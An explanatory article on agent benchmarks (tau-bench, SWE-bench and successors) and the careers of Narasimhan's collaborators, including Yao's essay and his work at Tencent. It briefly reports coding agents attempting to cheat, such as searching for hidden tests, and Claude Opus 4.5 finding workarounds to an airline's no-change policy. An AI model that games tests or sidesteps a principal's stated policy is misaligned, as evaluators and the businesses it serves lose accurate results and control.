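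The coding agents searched the records by keyword and read few of them. In the largest banking tasks, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. They also rarely asked the client questions. When a client was available, builds in which the agent asked no questions averaged 16%, compared with 50% for those in which it asked four or more. Easier tasks might explain some of that difference, but one agent searched three times for a figure that the client would have provided if asked.

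Depending on the system, 17% to 42% of runs included something close to an attempt to cheat, such as looking for the hidden tests. None succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers out of the environment. They had also changed the names and policy details in the airline and retail tasks, in case models had memorised the public versions.

### Rising scores and a short reign

Developers and independent testers quickly adopted the tau tests. In the table below, the later retail and airline scores come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The later telecom and banking scores come from the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models.

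| Tasks | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 88.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, 2025) |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 70.1% (Claude Opus 4.5, 2025) |
| Telecom | About 50% (2025) | 99.1% (JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, 2026) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, 2026) |

The scores in each row are only roughly comparable. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Opus 4.1 to play the customer and gave the agent extra instructions to avoid known mistakes.

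The top three models on telecom are within 0.3 points of each other, so that test no longer separates them. In June 2026, in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced telecom with the banking tasks and gave them 14% of the weight. Later that year Artificial Analysis replaced banking, by then worth 5%, with a test that has a wider range of business tasks and a private test set. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which has nine tests, none from the tau family.

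In March 2026, Sierra called tau-bench, its own benchmark, "the de facto standard". This was a fair description of its position in customer service at the time, but its place in general rankings has proved much less secure than SWE-bench's was.

### The airline tasks

Many of the original airline tasks had mistakes. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of a reliability study by Princeton researchers, keeps only 26 of the 50. Some of the other 24 had wrong passenger details in the answer key, or required the agent to violate the policy by canceling a flight. Others were ambiguous, or involved dates that had already passed.

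An agent that solved only the 26 sound tasks would score 52% on the full set. On Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, the best score is 56%, and eight entries fall between 48% and 56%. The flawed tasks may well have caused this plateau. But it must have been possible to pass some of them, since Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 70.1% on the version in tau²-bench. The Princeton researchers also removed one agent from the leaderboard because its worked examples included test tasks.

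Their newer study measures consistency separately from success. One agent solved 32.1% of the clean tasks but had a consistency score of 0.76, higher than the 0.73 of an agent that solved 72.3%. Failing the same tasks every time apparently counts as consistent, although it earns no credit under pass^k.

The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets, and in some tasks the answer key listed refusal as the correct response. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 looked for permitted ways to help instead, in one case for a customer whose relative had died. The program also marked these solutions wrong, whether Opus 4.5 cancelled the ticket and booked a new one or moved the customer to a higher cabin, where the airline allows changes, and then changed the flight.

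Anthropic described this as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy. Opus 4.5 stopped doing it when the policy made explicit that the airline wanted to prevent changes by any route. But cancelling and rebooking is hardly an abuse of the rules, since Yao and colleagues present it in the 2024 paper as the correct solution to their example, in which the customer had booked less than 24 hours earlier.

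Anthropic then wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks. Opus 4.5 had scored 70.1% on the original tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 70%. On the corrected tasks they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, a gap of about ten points. Anthropic had an interest in correcting a test on which its model had lost marks, but it advised against using the original airline tasks to compare any models, and it sent its fixes to Sierra.

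Sierra included several of Anthropic's fixes in tau³-bench, along with corrections from an audit by Amazon. The banking tasks also needed repairs, even though two reviewers had checked each one before release. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to Sierra's version 1.0.1, which corrects grading errors in conversations where the agent recovers from a problem. This change may account for some of the rise in banking scores, but probably not most of it, since Barres reports that the best score had already reached 37.4% by May.

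### A test run by a vendor

Sierra sells customer-service agents and also writes the benchmark tasks and maintains the answer keys. It benefits if buyers believe they need a specialist as well as a good model to build an agent. Hyper-tau-bench directly supports that message, because general coding agents did badly at the work Sierra sells.

There is little sign that Sierra has biased the results. In its papers, Sierra tests other companies' models and leaves out its own product. The original tasks are public, so Amazon, Anthropic and Princeton were able to find the mistakes in them. Sierra accepted corrections from a company whose scores the mistakes had lowered.

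Sierra's choice of what to measure is harder to check. Tau-bench scores agents on following company policy and gives no extra credit for pleasing the customer. Sierra's clients pay for agents that follow their policies, but a passengers' association might have chosen a different correct outcome for the bereaved customer with a basic economy ticket.

For hyper-tau-bench, the researchers have written a second set of 53 tasks that they will keep private. This should limit the kind of memorisation found with SWE-bench, but outsiders won't be able to check those tasks for mistakes, and the airline tasks suggest there will be some. A buyer should therefore give more weight to results on tasks that outsiders have audited, and shouldn't take the 23.9% as proof that it needs a vendor.

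### Narasimhan's work on safety testing

Narasimhan also has a project on reliability at Princeton University, under a programme on trustworthy AI run by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It aims to create tests of how reliable and consistent software-engineering agents are, and especially to find potential catastrophic failures. SWE-bench can't find these failures because it gives useless and destructive patches the same score of zero. The project takes its approach from ToolEmu, a 2023 test in which a language model simulates the results of an agent's tool calls, so that researchers can observe dangerous mistakes without using real tools.

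In *Probing AI Safety with Source Code* (2025), Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether models' safety training still holds when the format of a request changes, and argued that safety and capabilities should advance together. Narasimhan was one of the paper's three equal advisers.

Narasimhan has also co-written short statements about the effects of agents on society. In 2024 he and his co-authors wrote that they saw no direct harm in tau-bench, but that it would help create agents with "various consequences for the economy and society". In 2025 he, Barres and other colleagues called standard benchmarks crucial for "ensuring societal control" of AI and said that agents must work safely with people before businesses rely on them.

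## Where students and collaborators took the work, 2024–2026

Shunyu Yao, the doctoral student who had led ReAct and tau-bench, was a researcher at OpenAI by August 2024, according to his homepage. In December 2025 Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, put him in charge of its language models. John Yang, who led SWE-bench with Carlos Jimenez, went from Princeton to Stanford University and kept building tests of coding agents. Both continued work they had begun with Narasimhan. It is harder to show that OpenAI or Tencent learned anything from Yao that they couldn't have learned from his papers.

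### Yao at OpenAI

OpenAI released two agents in early 2025. Operator clicks and types in its own web browser to do chores such as ordering groceries. Deep research searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. The credits in *Introducing Operator* (2025) list Yao among 18 "core" contributors, and those in *Introducing deep research* (2025) list him among 13 core contributors to the research. Other people led both projects. In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into a successor, ChatGPT agent, but these credits don't show whether Yao worked on it.

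Operator's design resembles ReAct's. The underlying model receives a screenshot, reasons in words about the next step, and then clicks, scrolls or types before receiving a new screenshot, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). The main difference is that OpenAI trained its model by reinforcement learning, whereas ReAct relied on prompting.

The shared method doesn't show who brought it to OpenAI, whose description mentions neither ReAct nor Yao. Anyone there could have read the ReAct paper, which had been public for more than two years. OpenAI also had its own experience with web agents. Reiichiro Nakano, one of Operator's two overall research leads, was the first author of the 2021 WebGPT paper.

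OpenAI also tried some requests ten times each. Operator's model found a suitable concert hall in London in 8 of 10 attempts when the request spelled out the hours and mentioned the website's filters, but in only 3 of 10 when it didn't. Tau-bench had drawn attention to this kind of inconsistency the year before, though again OpenAI doesn't connect the two.

Yao can be confused with another Shunyu Yao, a former theoretical physicist who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic and is now at Google DeepMind.

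### The argument of "The Second Half"

In April 2025, Yao connected his research with OpenAI's products in an essay, *The Second Half* (Yao, 2025). He argued that researchers had succeeded in the first half of AI by inventing methods, and he expected choosing problems and measuring progress on them to matter more than training in the second half, which was just beginning.

Yao began by noting that the field had rewarded methods more than benchmarks. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation benchmark first used to show its value had about 1,300. He thought this had been reasonable at the time, because good methods were hard to invent and worked on many tasks, whereas a benchmark usually just copied something people already did, such as translating or playing chess.

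Yao divides reinforcement learning into three parts: the learning algorithm, the environment, and the "priors", meaning what the agent knows before it starts learning. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms. OpenAI then tried to turn the whole digital world into environments, but an agent that learned one environment was no better at the next. Yao concluded that the missing part was prior knowledge, which language models get from training on huge amounts of text.

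That knowledge wasn't enough by itself. CALM, Yao's own game player, needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and couldn't transfer what it learned. Yao's remedy was the one in ReAct, to let the agent think between moves. Adding thoughts to an agent's possible actions ought to make its task harder, though, because there are infinitely many thoughts and none of them changes the world. He compared it to choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. If someone adds *n* empty boxes and the player picks at random, the expected winnings are

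$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{n+2}$$

dollars, which falls from half a million towards nothing as *n* grows. Yao's answer is that a language model doesn't pick at random. It has met similar thoughts in its training text, so it can choose ones that help it find the money. He admitted that he couldn't fully explain why this works.

In Yao's account, the general "recipe" is text training, scale and reasoning before acting, and the choice of learning algorithm hardly matters. He named deep research and OpenAI's computer-using agent among its results. This is first-hand evidence that he saw his Princeton work in those products, though he had an obvious reason to consider his own method essential.

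If one recipe works on almost everything, a specialised method has little value. Yao's illustration was a method that improves one task by 5%, followed by a new general model that improves it by 30% without even trying. Harder benchmarks don't help for long either, since the same recipe soon solves them. Yet AI had won at chess, law exams and mathematics olympiads without much visible effect on economic output. Yao called this the "utility problem" and blamed two habits in testing:

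- Tests usually have the agent work alone from start to finish, whereas a real customer answers questions along the way. Yao's example of a better test was tau-bench, with its simulated customer.
- Tests treat each task as separate and average the scores. A programmer gets better at fixing a project as she gets to know it, but a coding agent starts afresh on every issue.

The second criticism applies to SWE-bench, which Yao had co-authored. He wanted researchers to design tests that resemble real work, try the recipe on them, and invent something new where it fails.

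### How well does the argument hold up?

Later results support the claim about specialised methods. SWE-agent's carefully designed commands gave GPT-4 Turbo a large advantage in 2024, but newer models do well in an ordinary shell. Models have also quickly reached high scores on harder benchmarks, doing so within about a year on SWE-bench Pro and tau²-bench's telecom tasks.

His explanation of the utility problem is weaker. In April 2025, economic change may have been slow simply because useful agents had barely gone on sale. OpenAI had launched Operator less than three months earlier, as a preview for U.S. subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. Even with perfect tests, agents wouldn't have produced much economic growth by then.

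Coding agents are also an awkward case for Yao. In a public talk in June 2026, included in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*, he recalled thinking that an AI able to do SWE-bench's tasks might be worth tens or hundreds of billions. He said the figure now looked more like trillions. But SWE-bench has both faults he described, because the agent works alone and starts afresh on every task. If he is right about the money, developers got a very valuable product while aiming at a test with those faults. That fits his broader point about the importance of choosing a useful problem better than it fits his diagnosis of what was wrong with the tests.

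### Yao at Tencent

Tencent announced Yao's appointment on 17 December 2025. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he became chief AI scientist, reporting to the company's president, and took charge of two new departments, one for language models and one for the computing systems behind them. Tencent's models are called Hunyuan, or Hy for short.

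In the June talk, Yao said he joined Tencent partly because its many products gave him good problems to solve, although the company's culture mattered more to him. He criticised a habit in China of gaming leaderboards and said developers should build tests from real use. He explained that benchmark questions tend to be long and precise, while a real user types a vague sentence or two and then keeps asking follow-up questions. Tencent releases preview versions of its models partly to find basic faults that leaderboards miss.

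Yao's actions mostly match his stated views. Before Tencent's own text training was ready, he sent his strongest engineers to improve its chatbot, Yuanbao, and had to work hard to persuade colleagues who didn't see the point. Zheng reported in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (2026) that the Hunyuan team, which Yao runs, had come to care less about outside rankings and made users' experience its goal, and that Yao had cut a lot of useless training data. When users asked in November 2026 why the team hadn't published a score on SWE-bench, which Yao co-authored, it answered that older benchmarks were saturated, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

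The team publishes results on newer, harder public benchmarks, such as Agents' Last Exam. In his essay, Yao described replacing a saturated test with a harder one as inertia, unless the new test also changes the set-up.

Training also remains a priority. Yao said his team had completely rebuilt its systems for training on text and for reinforcement learning. Its models grew from 295 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) with Hy3 preview in April 2026 to 770 billion with Hy4 preview in August. The team says it is investing heavily in reinforcement learning and that its next generation of models will be much bigger. Yao said the formula was to get the infrastructure and data right, and called the algorithm "relatively simple". This agrees with his essay's view of algorithms, but the company still seems to be working hard to carry out the recipe before it can move on to choosing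 problems, perhaps because a laboratory trying to catch up has no other option.

Outsiders also can't check tests built from a company's own products. The News International's *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026) reports that Tencent had 163 experts compare models on 203 engineering tasks without knowing which was which. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99 out of 4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 2.94 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 2.92. A lead of 0.05 points could easily be chance, and Tencent chose the tasks. Outsiders could correct SWE-bench and tau-bench because the tasks were public. Private tests are harder to game, but readers have to trust the company. Tencent was still promoting its position when it launched the finished Hy4 in November, announcing that the model ranked among the world's leading open-source models (Tencent, 2026).

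The meaning of Yao's phrase has also changed. In *The Second Half*, it referred to a change in how researchers should work. Tencent started late in the AI race. Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, quotes Yao responding to worries that the company was slow by telling the June audience that the second half of the race was "just starting". In the same talk, he complained that people were overusing the term.

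Yao said he had recently reread his Princeton dissertation, which ended with four directions for future work: training models to be agents, deploying them safely and reliably, making scientific discoveries, and helping people. He felt fortunate to be working on exactly these now at Tencent. He was speaking at a promotional event, where a Tencent executive asked the questions, and the English text is a machine translation with some wrong dates. His remarks are good evidence of what he thinks he is doing, but weaker evidence of what Tencent has gained.

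His recollections also deserve some caution. He recalled a night in July 2022 when he first connected a Google language model to Wikipedia and it answered a question over several steps. As far as he knew, nobody had connected a large language model to the internet this way before, but WebGPT had done so in 2021, and his own essay mentions it.

### Yang's next three projects

John Yang worked with Narasimhan before SWE-bench, as a co-author of WebShop (2022) and first author of InterCode (2023), a benchmark in which a model runs its code, sees the result and tries again. According to his homepage, Yang did his master's degree at Princeton under Narasimhan and is now a second-year doctoral student at Stanford, advised by Ludwig Schmidt and Diyi Yang. The homepage lists three further projects, each addressing a limitation of SWE-bench.

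SWE-bench has enough tasks to test a model but not to train one, so SWE-smith creates more by deliberately introducing bugs into working projects. A bug becomes a task if it makes some of the project's existing tests fail, and the original code serves as a known solution. This method produced 50,000 training tasks, about 22 times as many as SWE-bench has. Artificial bugs may differ from the ones people report, so a model trained on them could become good at fixing artificial bugs without becoming equally good at fixing real ones.

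In CodeClash, each model writes a program to pursue a goal, such as winning a game, and the programs compete, so no reference solution is needed. The models then revise their programs and compete again. A good program can't fail because it uses the wrong function name, as happened with pylint-4551, and there is no maximum score for models to reach as long as their opponents keep improving. Later rounds also build on earlier ones, which partly addresses Yao's complaint about isolated tasks. But a win shows only that a model beat those particular opponents, and one model will come first even if all of them write poor programs.

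ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild a whole piece of software. The model can read the documentation and observe how the finished program behaves, but it has to write the code itself. The benchmark judges the new program by its behaviour, so the model can organise the code as it likes. When Yang and his colleagues launched ProgramBench in May 2026, every model scored 0%. The tasks were clearly hard, but identical scores can't show which models are better. SWE-bench scores also began close to zero, and that benchmark became useful as models improved.

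Yang carried the method behind these projects over from Princeton. SWE-smith reuses SWE-bench's central idea, that a program's own tests can judge a repair. There is no testimony that Narasimhan suggested any of the three projects, and Yang's Stanford advisers may have had just as much influence on them. Yang has also written a position paper with researchers from Stanford, Princeton and two other universities, arguing that research on AI coding should pay more attention to people. Yao's essay similarly criticized tests in which agents work alone, but this doesn't show that one influenced the other.

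### Hiring people and reading papers

Narasimhan's other collaborators had varied ties to him, and calling them all his students would exaggerate his role.

| Person | Connection to Narasimhan | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos Jimenez | Doctoral student | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
| Howard Chen | Co-author | WebShop |
| Alexander Wettig | Co-author; student of Danqi Chen at Princeton | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
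| Ofir Press | Co-author; postdoctoral researcher at Princeton | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
| Kilian Lieret | Co-author | SWE-agent |
| Theodore Sumers | Co-author; student of Thomas Griffiths | CoALA |
| Noah Shinn | Co-author | Reflexion, tau-bench |
| Quan Shi | Co-author | τ-Knowledge, hyper-tau-bench |

The clearest case of collaborators moving together is Sierra, where Narasimhan, Yao and Shinn built tau-bench after writing Reflexion as academics. They remained interested in agents that respond to feedback, but they didn't bring Reflexion to the company because it doesn't suit customer service.

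SWE-bench spread mainly through files that anyone could download. Cognition, for example, used it for Devin. Yao was already working at OpenAI when the company released SWE-bench Verified, but he is not credited with the project in the announcement, which Jimenez and Yang helped write. ReAct was equally easy to copy. *Shunyu Yao*, an award profile from Innovators Under 35, calls it the most widely adopted method for building language agents but gives no figures.

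A company that hires a researcher probably gains judgement that doesn't fit into a paper. Yao said that decisions about whom to recruit, when to release a model and which compromises to accept have no clear formula and depend on "taste". He may also attract other researchers. By July 2026 Yonglong Tian, who had worked with Yao at OpenAI, had joined Tencent's language-model department to work on models that handle images. Zheng reports the move but doesn't attribute it to Yao.
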